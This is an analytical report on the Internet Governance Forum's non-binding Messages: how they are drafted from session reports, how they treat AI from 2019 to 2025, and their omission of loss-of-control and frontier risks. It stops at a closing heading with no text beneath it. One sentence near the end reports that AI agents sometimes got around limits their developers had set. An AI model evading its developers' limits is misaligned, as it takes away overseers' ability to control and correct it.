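# The Internet Governance Forum's "Messages": how they are drafted, what they say about AI, and whether they should be firmer

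## What the IGF Messages are and how they began

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual United Nations meeting on internet and digital policy, usually held in a different country each year. Governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts take part on an equal footing, which people in the field call a "multistakeholder" arrangement. The forum does not negotiate anything, but since 2017 each meeting has produced a set of short, non-binding points called the IGF Messages. These are usually named after the host city, as in the Kyoto Messages or the Riyadh Messages. The latest are the Lillestrøm Messages, from the June 2025 meeting in Norway. The next meeting is in Nairobi on 14–18 December 2026.

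### Who runs the forum

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The Tunis Agenda, a text from the second part, asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a new forum for policy dialogue. The forum's first meeting opened on 30 October 2006. The General Assembly extended its mandate by ten years in 2015 and made the forum permanent in December 2025.

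The IGF Secretariat, a small staff under the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), does the permanent work and curates the Messages. A Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) plans the programme of the annual meeting. The UN Secretary-General appoints its members, 40 of them for 2025. The host government provides the venue and helps to shape the most visible part of the week. The summary of the Lillestrøm meeting (IGF, 2025) lists Norway as co-organiser, with DESA and the Secretariat, of the sessions for ministers and chief executives. A 15-member Leadership Panel has worked since 2022 on strategy and on making the forum better known.

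Most of the programme comes from participants. They submitted over 730 session proposals for Lillestrøm, and the final programme had 262 sessions. None of the bodies that run the forum can make decisions about the internet on the forum's behalf. Kurtis Lindqvist, who heads ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names and internet addresses, called the IGF "an open space for dialogue, not negotiation" at Lillestrøm.

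### From a chair's report to the Geneva Messages

The IGF does not negotiate, so its meetings have no obvious closing document. Wolfgang Kleinwächter's *Internet Governance Forum* (2018), an account of the Geneva meeting for the German journal *Vereinte Nationen*, lists what had counted as the outcome until then: a closing report by the chair of the MAG, session transcripts, and workshop reports. These were public, but most of them were long, and anyone who wanted to know what had been said about a subject at the forum had to read through the sessions one by one.

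The IGF had been under pressure for years to produce something easier to use. A working group of the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development had recommended more tangible outcomes and more visibility, and the organisers were still measuring their progress since 2012 against its recommendations in the IGF's *Report on the Implementation of the Outcomes of the World Summit* (2017). Kleinwächter adds that the IGF's ten-year renewal in 2015 came with an expectation of more concrete results.

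Some people also worried that governments were losing interest. Digital Watch's *IGF* (2018), a commentary from the Geneva Internet Platform, gave as one possible reason for their dwindling participation that the forum needed to produce "more than just debate and reflection". The evidence for a steady decline is mixed, since the IGF counted government delegations from almost a hundred countries at Geneva in 2017 and reported that government participation had risen again. But the complaint about results also appears in the transcript of the open-microphone session that closed the Geneva meeting (IGF, 2017), where one speaker recalled hearing people ask whether the forum was "just a talk shop". Another said that working groups had produced good material that nobody seemed to talk about, and asked, "why is the IGF so bad at celebrating its successes?"

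The IGF (2017) announced on its page for the Swiss-hosted meeting that "short, non-binding 'Geneva messages'" would synthesise two high-level sessions and five main sessions. The host country drafted them with the Secretariat and the organisers of the main sessions, and the MAG's chair was also involved. They went online during the week, as the sessions ended. Krystyna Marty Lang of the Swiss foreign ministry read out a few of them in her closing speech. One was that data must be able to move freely for the digital economy to work, but that this has to be weighed against protecting people's data. She called the Messages an innovation for the global IGF, though national and regional IGFs, which are independent forums that follow the same model, had already tried them.

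The first Messages summarised seven main-stage sessions from a programme of more than two hundred, and did not cover the workshops. Kleinwächter saw them as a middle way because they recorded the substance of a discussion while respecting what he calls the Tunis Agenda's ban on negotiation.

### From Paris to Lillestrøm

The Messages could easily have ended after the 2017 Geneva meeting. They probably continued because successive hosts wanted more concrete outputs. Digital Watch notes that Switzerland, France and Germany, which hosted the 2017, 2018 and 2019 meetings, all supported such outputs. President Emmanuel Macron told the Paris meeting that the forum should produce tangible proposals, which is much more than the Messages attempt.

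Two sets of messages came out of Paris, which makes the record confusing. The official set is the Secretariat's, which covers eight themes and which the IGF (2019) printed with the chair's summary as "IGF Messages". The IGF's publications page explains that the Secretariat worked theme by theme from the session reports, together with the session organisers. The messages therefore expanded from a handful of plenaries to the wider programme in Paris, a year before Berlin, which often gets the credit.

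The other set, called the "Paris Messages", is unofficial despite its name. Four French organisations produced it: the domain registry AFNIC, the French Digital Council (CNNum), the think tank Renaissance Numérique and the French chapter of the Internet Society. Over a hundred volunteers, many of them students, reported on the sessions for it. In their press release, CNNum's *La société civile et la communauté technique françaises ont contribué aux Messages* (2018), the four groups describe the Secretariat's Messages as complementary to their own. The *Paris Messages for the IGF 2018* open with a "whereas" clause, like a resolution, and include the view that AI should sometimes be banned in very sensitive areas such as diplomacy. That sentence is the four groups' summary of the debates as they heard them, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the Secretariat's text.

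The Messages took their settled form at the 2019 meeting in Berlin. The organisers cut the themes from eight to three, and the IGF (2019) described the Messages as a distillation of 200 sessions, meant to give decision-makers an overview of "the most current thinking on key Internet governance issues". The Secretariat used almost the same phrase for the 2025 meeting in Lillestrøm. Berlin's Messages drew on the organisers' reports and the live discussions, and the IGF (2019) kept updating them after the meeting as more session reports came in.

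The pandemic moved the forum online in 2020, so that year's texts are called the "IGF 2020 Messages" instead of being named after a host city. The Secretariat wrote them from session reports, discussions and transcripts, and the IGF (2020) issued them in the six official UN languages. For the Katowice Messages in 2021, session organisers identified key takeaways and calls for action for use in the drafting. After public comment, the IGF (2021) marked the text as final on 6 January 2022. For Addis Ababa in 2022, the organisers took the five themes from plans for the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states were then preparing and adopted in 2024. The IGF (2022) presented that year's Messages as the forum's contribution to the compact.

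The table covers the full series. The session counts for 2020, 2022 and 2024 come from drafts of the meeting summaries, IGF (2020), IGF (2022) and IGF (2024). Those for 2021 and 2023 come from the final versions, IGF (2021) and IGF (2023).

| Year | Host city | Sessions | Themes of the Messages | Did AI have its own theme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Geneva | over 200 | None; Messages from seven sessions | No |
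| 2018 | Paris | 171 | Eight: cybersecurity, trust and privacy; development and innovation; inclusion; emerging technologies; evolution of internet governance; human rights, gender and youth; media and content; technical topics | No; under emerging technologies |
| 2019 | Berlin | 200 | Three: data governance; digital inclusion; security and resilience | No |
| 2020 | Online | 275 | Four: data; environment; inclusion; trust | No |
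| 2021 | Katowice | 318 | Six: inclusion and human rights; access; emerging regulation; environment; inclusive governance and digital rights; trust and security | No |
| 2022 | Addis Ababa | 300+ | Five: access and human rights; fragmentation; data and privacy; safety and accountability; advanced technologies including AI | Shared |
| 2023 | Kyoto | 355 | Eight: AI and emerging technologies; fragmentation; cybersecurity; data governance; digital divides; global governance; human rights; sustainability | Shared |
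| 2024 | Riyadh | 307 | Four: innovation and risk; peace, development and sustainability; human rights and inclusion; digital governance | No; a sub-heading, "Governing artificial intelligence" |
| 2025 | Lillestrøm | 262 | Four: trust and resilience; sustainable and responsible innovation; access and digital rights; digital cooperation | No |

Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The IGF (2022) gave the number of sessions at Addis Ababa as "nearly 300" on one page and "300+" on another. The overview box in the 2025 Summary Report refers to eight themes but lists four, which is the correct number.

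The last column is a poor guide to how much the Messages say about AI. The organisers usually choose the themes after a public call for suggestions, so the themes, and AI's place among them, change from year to year. AI shared a heading with other technologies in 2022 and 2023, then lost it while interest in the subject was growing. A reader who wants everything on AI in the Riyadh and Lillestrøm sets has to read all four themes in each.

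### What "non-binding" means, and the disclaimer

Kleinwächter writes that the Messages, unlike resolutions, declarations or agreements, have no status in international law, and that participants neither negotiate them nor need to reach consensus on them. As a result, no government has signed them. A delegation that dislikes a Message cannot vote against it, but it also does not need to enter a reservation or report on what it has done in response.

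The wording of the Messages can make them look negotiated. One of the Riyadh Messages, in the final text from the IGF (2024), reads "The UN Security Council should monitor telecommunications in the conflicts". In a resolution, that sentence would have been negotiated, but here it records a view raised in the sessions and does not bind the Security Council. Claims of agreement can mislead in the same way. The cybersecurity section of the Secretariat's 2018 Messages begins "All stakeholders agree", but there was no procedure by which all stakeholders could have agreed or refused to. The phrase gives the drafters' impression of the discussion, which may well be accurate.

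The UN also distances itself from the views in the Messages. The Addis Ababa and Riyadh Messages both carry a notice that the views in them "do not necessarily reflect those of the United Nations Secretariat", and the Summary Reports of 2021, 2023 and 2025 open with the same words. The United Nations Secretariat is the UN's entire civil service, under the Secretary-General. The IGF Secretariat is a small unit within it, so UN staff curate text whose views the UN does not necessarily share. The notice also includes a warning that designations and terminology may not conform to UN practice, so anyone who copies the name of a territory or a technical term from a Message into an official paper should check it first.

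Others may use the Messages if they find them useful. Kleinwächter expected them to offer orientation to organisations running projects and to states negotiating treaties. The organisers of the Berlin meeting meant the Messages on security for two UN groups then working on the conduct of states in cyberspace. A week after the meeting, the IGF presented a document to one of these groups in New York, but it was the report of an IGF working group on cybersecurity, known as a Best Practice Forum, and not the Messages.

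### Documents easily mistaken for the Messages

That report is one of several texts that appear around an IGF meeting and can be mistaken for Messages. The most similar is the **Summary Report**, the full record of the meeting. The 2025 edition includes the Lillestrøm Messages as an annex, after some forty pages of speeches, statistics, donors and accounts of the various tracks. Quotations from those pages are not Messages. For example, the report records that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt argued on stage at the opening that people should share in the economic value that comes from their data.

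The **youth messages** share the name but appear separately from the Lillestrøm Messages in the Summary Report. They represent the views of the young people who took part in that track. In 2025 there were seven, drawn from a series of workshops and a Global Youth Summit, and nearly all were about social media and age verification. One request was that platforms turn off addictive features such as infinite scroll.

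The parliamentary track's output looks much more official than the Messages. It begins "We, parliamentarians", follows with a preamble of "recognizing" and "reaffirming", and then, in numbered paragraphs, calls on parliaments to act. Nearly 120 members and staff from more than 30 countries attended the Lillestrøm track. They could not commit their parliaments or the IGF, so the resolution-like form adds no legal force.

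**Policy Network reports** come from groups that each study one subject, such as AI, between annual meetings. The reports are longer than the Messages and contain more argument, and their authority comes from the people who worked on them. The IGF (2025) calls the Lillestrøm Messages the "primary outcome" in its list of 2025 outputs and lists the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence separately, under work between meetings.

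The last group is **statements by the host country**, where the shared city name causes the most confusion. Macron used the 2018 meeting to launch the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a French initiative. In December 2024 Saudi Arabia introduced a "Riyadh Declaration" on AI, as Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia launches Riyadh Declaration for inclusive and innovative AI* (2024) reports. It promotes AI for digital access, literacy, public health and economic inclusion, and the Saudi communications minister presented it as backed by the crown prince. A citation to "Riyadh 2024" on AI could mean either this declaration or the Riyadh Messages. The dates help distinguish them, since the Saudi government launched its declaration at the start of the meeting and the Secretariat published the draft Messages on the last day, 19 December.

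## How a set of Messages is drafted

The Lillestrøm meeting ran from 23 to 27 June 2025, and the Secretariat published a draft of the Messages on the last day. It can work that quickly because the organisers of each session report on it and supply most of the raw material for the Messages.

### From session report to final text

After each session, its organiser, which may be a government, a company, a campaign group or a UN body, files a report. The IGF (2025) publishes all the reports together on one page and invites organisers to pick out two kinds of point for the Messages. A **key takeaway** is the main point from the session. One Lillestrøm workshop on AI policy research, for example, concluded that several complementary frameworks would serve the world's regions better than a single structure for governing AI. A **call to action** is a recommendation for what someone should do next.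 For example, a session on cybercrime in Africa recommended that African countries check their laws for gaps.

The Secretariat then chooses among these points, edits them and sorts them under the meeting's themes. In the introduction to the final Messages, the IGF (2025) says that reports from national, regional and youth IGFs also informed the text, but it gives no criteria for choosing the points. The Secretariat must leave a lot out, since the programme had 262 sessions and the full set of Messages probably has fewer than a hundred points, judging by the 42 in the draft under the first two of the four themes.

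Once the draft was online, the IGF (2025) gave people 17 days, until 14 July, to email comments to the Secretariat. The Secretariat then finalized the text and annexed it to the Summary Report. The Kyoto and Riyadh Messages were produced in much the same way.

It is unclear how many sessions fed into the Lillestrøm text. The draft gave its source as "over 150 sessions" (IGF, 2025), and the final version changed this to 262. Organisers probably kept sending in reports after the meeting. But 262 is also the size of the whole programme, including lightning talks, networking events and book launches, and the IGF was already using that figure during the comment period. It is safer to read 262 as the number of sessions that could have contributed.

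### What organisers have to file

The IGF's report template for the 2018 Paris meeting (IGF, 2018) allowed each session up to three key messages, in 150 words or less, and another 150 words on where the speakers agreed and disagreed. Organisers had 12 hours after the session to send a short report and until 23 November to send a long one.

The IGF also asked organisers for material by 2 November, before the meeting began, and told them that the three key messages were the most important part. An organiser could therefore write down the main points of a discussion before it took place. Organisers could correct them in the short report, but they had only 12 hours to do so, in the middle of a busy conference.

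The Lillestrøm reports vary in length and layout. The workshop on AI policy research produced three takeaways, while one on responsible practices in internet infrastructure produced 14 takeaways and four recommended actions. The Council of Europe's report on AI and disinformation is continuous prose with no list of takeaways. If an organiser sends nothing more concise than a report like that, the Secretariat has to decide what the main point was.

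### Tracing a Message on AI and content moderation

One of the Lillestrøm Messages on AI concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Online platforms increasingly use LLMs to decide which posts to remove or flag, and the Message warns that these models may reinforce discrimination, censorship and surveillance. It adds that most platforms adapt a few existing models instead of building their own, so choices made in training one model spread to many platforms and concentrate power.

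The likely source is a workshop on 24 June organised by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation. The opening speaker in the transcript, IGF's *Generative AI and LLMs in Content Moderation Rights and Risks* (2025), says research has shown that LLMs "can reinforce existing systemic discrimination, censorship and surveillance". The speaker then names concentration of power as one of the most pressing problems ECNL found in its own research over the previous year.

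Two months before the workshop, ECNL (2025) had published a summary of that research, which warns of the same three harms in the same order: "systemic discrimination, censorship, and surveillance". The Secretariat's draft repeated them on 27 June. The final version changed only the grammar of this Message, replacing "hold risks in reinforcing" with "pose risks of reinforcing".

So an argument that one organisation, ECNL, had already published went through a workshop and into the Messages in three days, almost word for word. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the speaker said that hundreds of people from civil society, universities and industry had contributed to the research. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* also lists workshop speakers from three other organisations, including the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group.

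The Message does not name ECNL, and it omits a point made in both the summary and the opening remarks, that LLMs could also make moderation more adaptable. Anyone who cites the ECNL report and the Message as separate sources for the same risk is probably counting one piece of research twice.

The same person can also have several roles in a session. IGF's *Generative AI LLMs in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), a programme page, lists one ECNL staff member as speaker, moderator and rapporteur (the person who writes the report). The event has the same organiser and nearly the same title as the workshop discussed above, so the page may be an earlier listing of it.

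### A Message assembled from parts

A Message on AI ethics shows more of the Secretariat's editing. The first of its three sentences asks policymakers to design AI regulation that protects public values and still allows innovation. The second warns against treating ethics as an afterthought in emerging technologies. The third calls ethics "a core competency for all stakeholders" and asks developers to weigh ethics and sustainability against technical results.

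The last two sentences of the Message closely match an IGF session report from Pirate Parties International, an association of political parties that campaign on digital rights. Both use the phrase "core competency." But the session was about ethics in computer networking and its report never mentions AI, so the Message's first sentence, on AI regulation, must have come from somewhere else.

The participants had also proposed case studies of ethical failures, surveys of how people experience networks, and ethics training for engineers. The Message includes none of these practical proposals, only the general principle, which hardly anyone would dispute. The report is undated and may have been written after the draft, so the only evidence of a link is the wording, but the match is too close to be a coincidence.

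### What changed after the draft

Most of the AI points changed little or not at all during the comment period. The four on AI, work and skills are the same in both versions. But even a small edit by the Secretariat could change the meaning, as this comparison shows.

| Subject | Draft, 27 June | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI's use of energy and resources | "should be a key component of equitable AI governance" | "is a key component of equitable AI governance" | A proposal becomes a statement of fact |
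| Open-source AI | can cut costs and energy use "dramatically" | can "significantly reduce" them | Slightly weaker |
| The Global Digital Compact | "a practical framework that guides our daily work" | "a practical framework that should guide our daily work" | A statement of fact becomes a proposal |
| A mechanism to respond when conflict cuts communications | "The possibility should be explored of establishing" one | "The establishment of" one "should allow" an effective response | An idea to explore becomes a recommendation |

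In both versions, the energy Message also asks governments and industry to require AI developers to measure and report energy use, emissions and water impacts, so the change in the table makes little practical difference. The change to the Message on conflict matters more, because a government could easily accept the draft wording and object to the final one.

The Secretariat also added a sentence to a second Message on content moderation. It is about AI-generated answers that are detached from their sources, which supposedly makes it impossible to identify the reliable ones. The claim is much stronger than the rest of the Message, and the grammar is worse. The sentence may have come from a late report or an emailed comment, but the two versions alone are not enough to tell which. Anyone who quoted the draft in June 2025 should check the quotation against the final text.

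### Where the method falls short

The IGF presents the Lillestrøm Messages as views expressed by the multistakeholder community, though each one may come from a single session. Anyone can comment on the draft, but no step in the procedure checks whether the wider community, or even the people in the room, agree. The Messages also do not name their sessions, so a reader cannot tell whether a point was made by ministers on the main stage or by a campaign group in a side room.

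A Message can omit the context of a point as well as who made it. The session on cybercrime in Africa, organised by the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, concluded that crimes causing personal harm matter as much as those that cost victims money. The corresponding Lillestrøm Message makes the same comparison and recommends training for the same people, "from law enforcement to prosecutors and judges". But it does not mention Africa, so the session's conclusions read as advice to every country.

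Sorting by theme also places some points under unexpected headings. In the Riyadh Messages, a point about digital identity appears under the sub-heading on governing AI. The Lillestrøm Message on autonomous weapons is under "Digital infrastructure", where few people interested in AI would look for it.

The chance to comment on a draft matters most when the subject is controversial. One of the final Lillestrøm Messages on online safety calls for the IGF community to help pilot solutions that uphold "both strong encryption and lawful access". Many security experts believe that no system can do both, because criminals could also use any access built for the police. This Message is missing from the online safety list in the draft. The Secretariat may have moved it from another heading, but if it was added late, people who disagreed with it had no chance to comment before it became final.

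Some of the people closest to the IGF think the procedure is too weak. In *Beyond permanence*, a paper that followed a webinar of the MAG's working group on strategy, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) describe it as "an overnight selection of extracts from submissions by workshop organisers" and conclude that it "is not adequate". They argue that if the IGF wants international bodies to take its outputs seriously, its process has to withstand their scrutiny. Better editing will not achieve this if the IGF only starts to think about its output once the discussions are over. They concede that a stronger procedure would be hard to design, and that the present Messages effectively tell the general public what the IGF discussed.

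The draft can fairly be called "overnight", but the final text had more than two weeks of review, during which the Secretariat corrected some mistakes. An email to the Secretariat cannot, however, establish whether a session's participants agreed with what its organiser wrote. It would be much easier to make each Message traceable to its source. At the same webinar, Cassa and Esterhuysen report, Craig Stanley-Adamson, the British government's head of global internet governance, called for explicit links between workshops and the final Messages.

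### How EuroDIG checks its messages

At the 2026 Brussels meeting of EuroDIG, the European counterpart of the IGF, rapporteurs presented a first draft of the messages at the end of each session, took feedback from the audience and sought "(rough) consensus" (EuroDIG, 2026). Rough consensus, a practice borrowed from internet engineering, does not require a vote or unanimity, but the group has to hear objections and deal with the serious ones. The team that organised the session then refined the text.

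If the ECNL workshop had worked this way, the speaker from the industry group could have asked for a line on what LLMs do well, and ECNL would have had to add it or explain why not. Participants would at least have known what the workshop was about to put on record.

The method records the agreement only of those who stayed until the end, and the organisers can still change the wording afterwards. It also takes time from the discussion and may favour sentences that nobody objects to. Esterhuysen herself told a Lillestrøm session that the IGF should tackle difficult questions "without seeking consensus on everything", according to the IGF session report. A rapporteur could address that concern by recording disagreements, which the IGF's 2018 template already allowed.

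EuroDIG presents its messages to the global IGF, whose Secretariat uses the reports of regional forums among its sources. A point that an audience has checked can therefore appear next to one that an organiser wrote alone, and readers cannot tell them apart.

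## What the Messages say about AI, and how to read it

In Berlin in 2019, only four Messages mentioned AI. In Lillestrøm in 2025, 19 of the 88 Messages were under headings about AI, and five others mentioned it. The Messages now cover many more AI topics, from journalism to water use, but few recommend a specific action to a specific body. They also almost entirely omit the risks from the most advanced AI systems.

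### 2019 to 2022: from data to "advanced technologies"

AI appeared in the Messages before Berlin. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 Messages* (2018) list it several times, along with blockchain or 5G, among technologies that could help with development and access.

The Berlin Messages treated AI mainly as a question about data. Three of the four that mention AI are in the official text on that theme, the Internet Governance Forum's *Data Governance* (2019). The first says that AI and open data can help countries meet the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The second warns that without effective governance AI can manipulate voters and stifle free expression. The third concerns the use of AI to identify individuals in data that is supposed to be anonymous. The fourth, on jobs, appears under digital inclusion in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2019 Messages* (2019) and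 points out that many people, especially in the Global South, lack the skills that future work will require.

The 2020 Messages still discussed AI mostly under the theme of data, but the focus shifted to people missing from that data. AI that uses incomplete data sets can deepen existing exclusion, and in health care the consequences can be fatal. The Messages link this to the three billion people then offline, whose needs AI and big data were not fully addressing.

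The Internet Governance Forum's *Katowice IGF Messages* (2021) contain only two short points on AI. One calls for a mix of self-regulation, soft law and hard rules, and the other for policies against misuse. Unusually, the same set also includes a Message that records a disagreement. Participants had not agreed whether to suspend the use of technologies such as facial recognition until there was adequate regulation, or whether to develop a binding agreement on technology and human rights. This Message is more informative than many statements of agreement because it identifies proposals that some people wanted and others opposed. None of the Messages under the AI headings in the next three sets records a disagreement.

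AI first appeared in a theme title at the 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa, as one of several "advanced technologies". The IGF published 12 Messages there, which are more sceptical than earlier Messages. One calls the assumption that technology necessarily improves equality "flawed". Another says the world is unlikely to reach agreement on AI norms in a single process, since most existing norms are soft law.

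### Kyoto, Riyadh and Lillestrøm

Generative AI had entered everyday life by the Kyoto meeting in October 2023. The Internet Governance Forum's *Kyoto IGF Messages* (2023) has 15 Messages on AI under four headings: three on global cooperation, five on governance, three on human rights and development, and four on generative AI. The best-known idea, from the governance group, is that the task now is to move from principles to "operationalizing AI governance". The same Message credits the G7's Hiroshima AI process, which Japan had started, with progress on principles. Others in the group call for regulation as well as codes of conduct, and for someone to track the AI plans that governments and others have already agreed.

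The IGF's Riyadh set has nine Messages under "Governing artificial intelligence", including the misplaced one on digital identity. The other eight are broader than Kyoto's and focus more on how regulation could go wrong. More of the practical material is under other headings. There are Messages on training judges to understand AI tools, on AI in government services, and on letting police use AI to detect crime and terrorism while parliaments watch over human rights.

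The IGF grouped 19 Lillestrøm Messages under five headings. Work and skills, the media, the "AI equity gap" and global cooperation have four Messages each, and "Ethical AI" has three. The firmest demand on AI in the whole set, for a legally binding treaty by 2026, is outside these headings, in the Message on autonomous weapons. That Message attributes the demand to the UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross, and itself calls only for discussions to be open and inclusive.

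The table compares the three sets by subject. It includes Messages from outside the AI headings where they bear on the point.

| Subject | Kyoto, 2023 | Riyadh, 2024 | Lillestrøm, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages under AI headings | 15 | 9 | 19 |
| Regulation | Necessary alongside codes of conduct and self-assessment | Needs balance; too much can hold AI back | Should protect public values and enable innovation |
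| AI-generated content | Label it and develop tools to detect it | Harder to recognise, so accountability is urgent | Fund local data sets for detecting deepfakes |
| Responsibility for AI harms | Clarify everyone's responsibilities during development | Examine everyone's roles over the whole lifecycle | Nothing specific to AI |
| Global South and underserved groups | A voice in AI policy | Access to AI tools and computing power | Local-language AI and local data sets |
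| AI's environmental footprint | Evaluate it carefully and openly | Nothing | Require reports on energy, emissions and water |
| Jobs | Nothing | Nothing | Part of a heading with four Messages |

### What stays the same and what changes

All these sets share three ideas: AI should respect human rights, the Global South or underserved groups should have more say and benefit more, and governments should not decide alone. This consistency is weaker evidence of a settled view than it seems, because some of the wording is reused. Katowice's main Message on AI says in one sentence that AI systems should be inclusive, open to audit and free of discrimination, and should respect democracy, human rights and the rule of law. The Kyoto Messages, two years later, repeat that sentence almost word for word in the introduction to the human rights theme. The repetition probably shows that a drafter reused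 the sentence, not that a second meeting independently reached the same conclusion.

The clearest improvement is on the environment. Kyoto's Message asks for careful evaluation of AI's environmental efficiency without saying who should do it, while Lillestrøm's specifies what to measure and who should report it.

The requests on behalf of poorer countries have also become more practical. In 2023 the main concern was that most AI policy discussion took place in and about the Global North. The 2025 Lillestrøm Messages also called for AI in local languages and data sets that reflect local cultures. This is a useful addition, because a country could have a seat in every AI forum and still have no system that works well in its main language.

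The Messages have made little progress on ethics. In 2023, the Kyoto Messages called for moving on from developing ethical guidelines to putting governance into operation. One Lillestrøm Message from 2025 makes much the same point, calling the implementation of ethical guidelines "paramount". But the rest of that Message is about what to consider when writing the guidelines, and the next lists what can go wrong without them. Another, on the media, goes a little further and says that someone needs to monitor whether declarations on ethical AI change anything in practice. Neither the Kyoto nor the Lillestrøm Messages say who should do this.

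The question of who is responsible when AI causes harm has a similar history. The Addis Ababa Messages called for accountability for any damage, the Kyoto Messages called for clarity about responsibilities, and the Riyadh Messages proposed examining them again. None of the Messages says how to divide responsibility between, for example, the company that trains a model and the hospital that uses it. The question no longer appears under the AI headings in the Lillestrøm Messages, but that doesn't mean anyone has answered it. The text depends on what session organisers submit, so a subject can drop out because nobody ran a session on it that year.

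### Where the Messages pull against each other

Two of the Riyadh Messages under the same heading are hard to combine. One says that AI systems are "transboundary, not patchwork" and calls for a collective effort to prevent regulatory fragmentation. The other warns that copying international approaches without adapting them is not sustainable. Governments could do both by agreeing on shared terms and technical standards while writing their own laws. But the Messages don't explain this, and a government could cite the first to support a treaty and the second to justify staying out of one.

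The warning about overregulation in the Riyadh Messages is even easier to misuse. It gives no example of a rule that goes too far. Anyone who quotes only the first half of the sentence changes its meaning by leaving out the statement that ethical standards, privacy and work against bias should not suffer.

Two of the Lillestrøm Messages are in tension over dependence on existing AI models. The Message on LLMs in content moderation treats platforms' reliance on a few existing models as a danger. Another advises small states and start-ups to compete by using open-source tools and strategic partnerships. A start-up that follows this advice by adapting someone else's open model becomes dependent in the way the first Message describes. That may still be the right choice, since training a model from scratch is very expensive, but a policymaker who reads only one of the Messages will miss the trade-off.

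### Three questions to ask of a Message

A reader can find the more useful Messages by asking of each one who should act, what they should do, and whether anyone could check that they had done it.

One of the Lillestrøm Messages says that AI must be governed "with human rights at the core". It does not say who should do this or what they would have to change, and almost any government could claim to be doing it already. The Message on energy reporting is more specific. It asks governments and industry to require that AI developers and deployers measure and report energy use, emissions and water impacts. A government could put that into law, and a journalist could then check whether the law exists and which companies have reported. However, the Message sets no deadline and does not say how large a system has to be before the duty applies.

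The next table applies the questions to the 19 Messages under an AI heading, which excludes the energy Message. A Message passes the first question if it names someone more specific than "we" or "stakeholders". It passes the second if it asks for a recognisable step, such as investing in training, and not only for balance, engagement or stronger partnerships. The third question applies only to Messages that pass the first two, because checking requires knowing who was asked to act and what they were asked to do.

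| Heading | Messages | Names who should act | Asks for a recognisable step | Does both | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, work and skills | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Content moderation, media and journalism | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equity gap, ethics and small players | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ethical AI | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Global AI cooperation | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **19** | **6** | **11** | **3** | **1** |

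The one that passes all three calls for national strategies to put environmental literacy and "green AI principles" into AI curricula. Anyone could check whether a curriculum includes them.

The other two that name an actor and a step are harder to check. One says education systems should teach people when to question AI, but sets no standard for success. The second says large technology companies should invest in open ecosystems and develop tools with smaller firms, but a company could claim to have complied after one small joint project.

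Some of these judgements are close. A strict reader could fail the curriculum Message too, because it addresses "national strategies" and not the ministries that write them. Even a generous reader who passed all three would count only three out of 19.

A Message that fails the test can still be useful. Two of the three on ethical AI name nobody, but they list subjects that AI guidelines should cover, including informed consent, human oversight and suicide awareness. An organisation writing its own guidelines could use them as a checklist. The test measures only how precise a Message is, so a Message can pass it and still make a bad recommendation.

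### What is missing

The full Kyoto, Riyadh and Lillestrøm texts do not mention loss of control over AI, where people could no longer correct or stop a system. They also do not mention catastrophic risk from AI, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) or AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with many steps on their own). No Message calls for testing models for dangerous abilities before release. The closest is a Kyoto Message stating that companies are expected to assess human rights risks when they design and use digital technologies, including AI.

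A few passages come close to these subjects:

- **Safety standards.** One of the Riyadh Messages says that "clear and unified standards are essential to ensure AI safety and reliability". This is the most direct reference to AI safety in the three sets. But the Message is mainly about policies for using AI, and it does not define safety or say who should write the standards.
- **Human control.** The strongest statement is in the older Addis Ababa set, where the IGF says that "ongoing human control remains essential" so that algorithms do not lead to "undesired or uncontrolled" outcomes. Kyoto mentions human control only as a principle for AI in cybersecurity. Riyadh and Lillestrøm refer to human oversight, without explaining what it would involve.
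- **Powerful general models.** Lillestrøm's Message on content moderation mentions "foundational models", but its concern is the power of the companies behind them and the effect on users' rights.

By late 2026, people working on AI governance were dealing with agents that could work alone for long periods and sometimes got around the limits their developers had set. Lawmakers and AI companies were arguing about outside testing, incident reporting and whether to slow development.

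The Lillestrøm Messages date from June 2025, too early to include the latest of these events. But timing does not explain the whole gap. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the risks of frontier AI three weeks after the Kyoto meeting ended, and neither of the next two sets of Messages covered the subject.

### Why the gap exists

One explanation is that the Messages reflect the people who propose sessions. In Berlin, for example, several organisers held sessions on the parts of AI they already worked on. The Internet Governance Forum lists sessions on AI and children's rights by UNICEF and a Harvard research centre, on AI and human rights by the Council of Europe and an EU rights agency, and on AI and sustainable development by Germany's development ministry and agency.

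More recent figures suggest that the people who shape the agenda are still mostly from outside the AI industry. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 Proposed Issues* shows 246 responses to the call for themes for this year's meeting. Civil society sent 109 of them, the private sector 49 and governments 37. The African group was the largest by region, with 85. This mix of contributors probably helps explain why the forum talks about exclusion, languages and access. The figures are only indirect evidence, since they count suggested themes rather than sessions, and one person can respond several times. One respondent did show interest in the missing subjects, proposing a track on AI evaluation, auditing and the oversight of foundation models.

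The other explanation is that the safety testing of AI models might seem to fall outside the remit of a forum about the internet. This is probably the weaker explanation, because the IGF has already taken up autonomous weapons, electronic waste, video games and the future of work, and the Kyoto Messages welcome its move from internet governance to wider digital issues. The remit may still matter indirectly, if specialists in advanced AI assume that the IGF is the wrong place for their work and take it to other bodies, including the UN's new AI bodies.

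Some of the gap may also come from the drafting. Li Junhua, the head of DESA, writes in his foreword to the IGF's 2025 Summary Report that participants were concerned about a lack of safeguards in AI governance. Some may have raised loss of control or dangerous capabilities in a session without the point reaching the final Messages. Anyone claiming that the IGF has ignored these risks should first search the session reports and transcripts.

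## Whether the IGF should issue firmer recommendations

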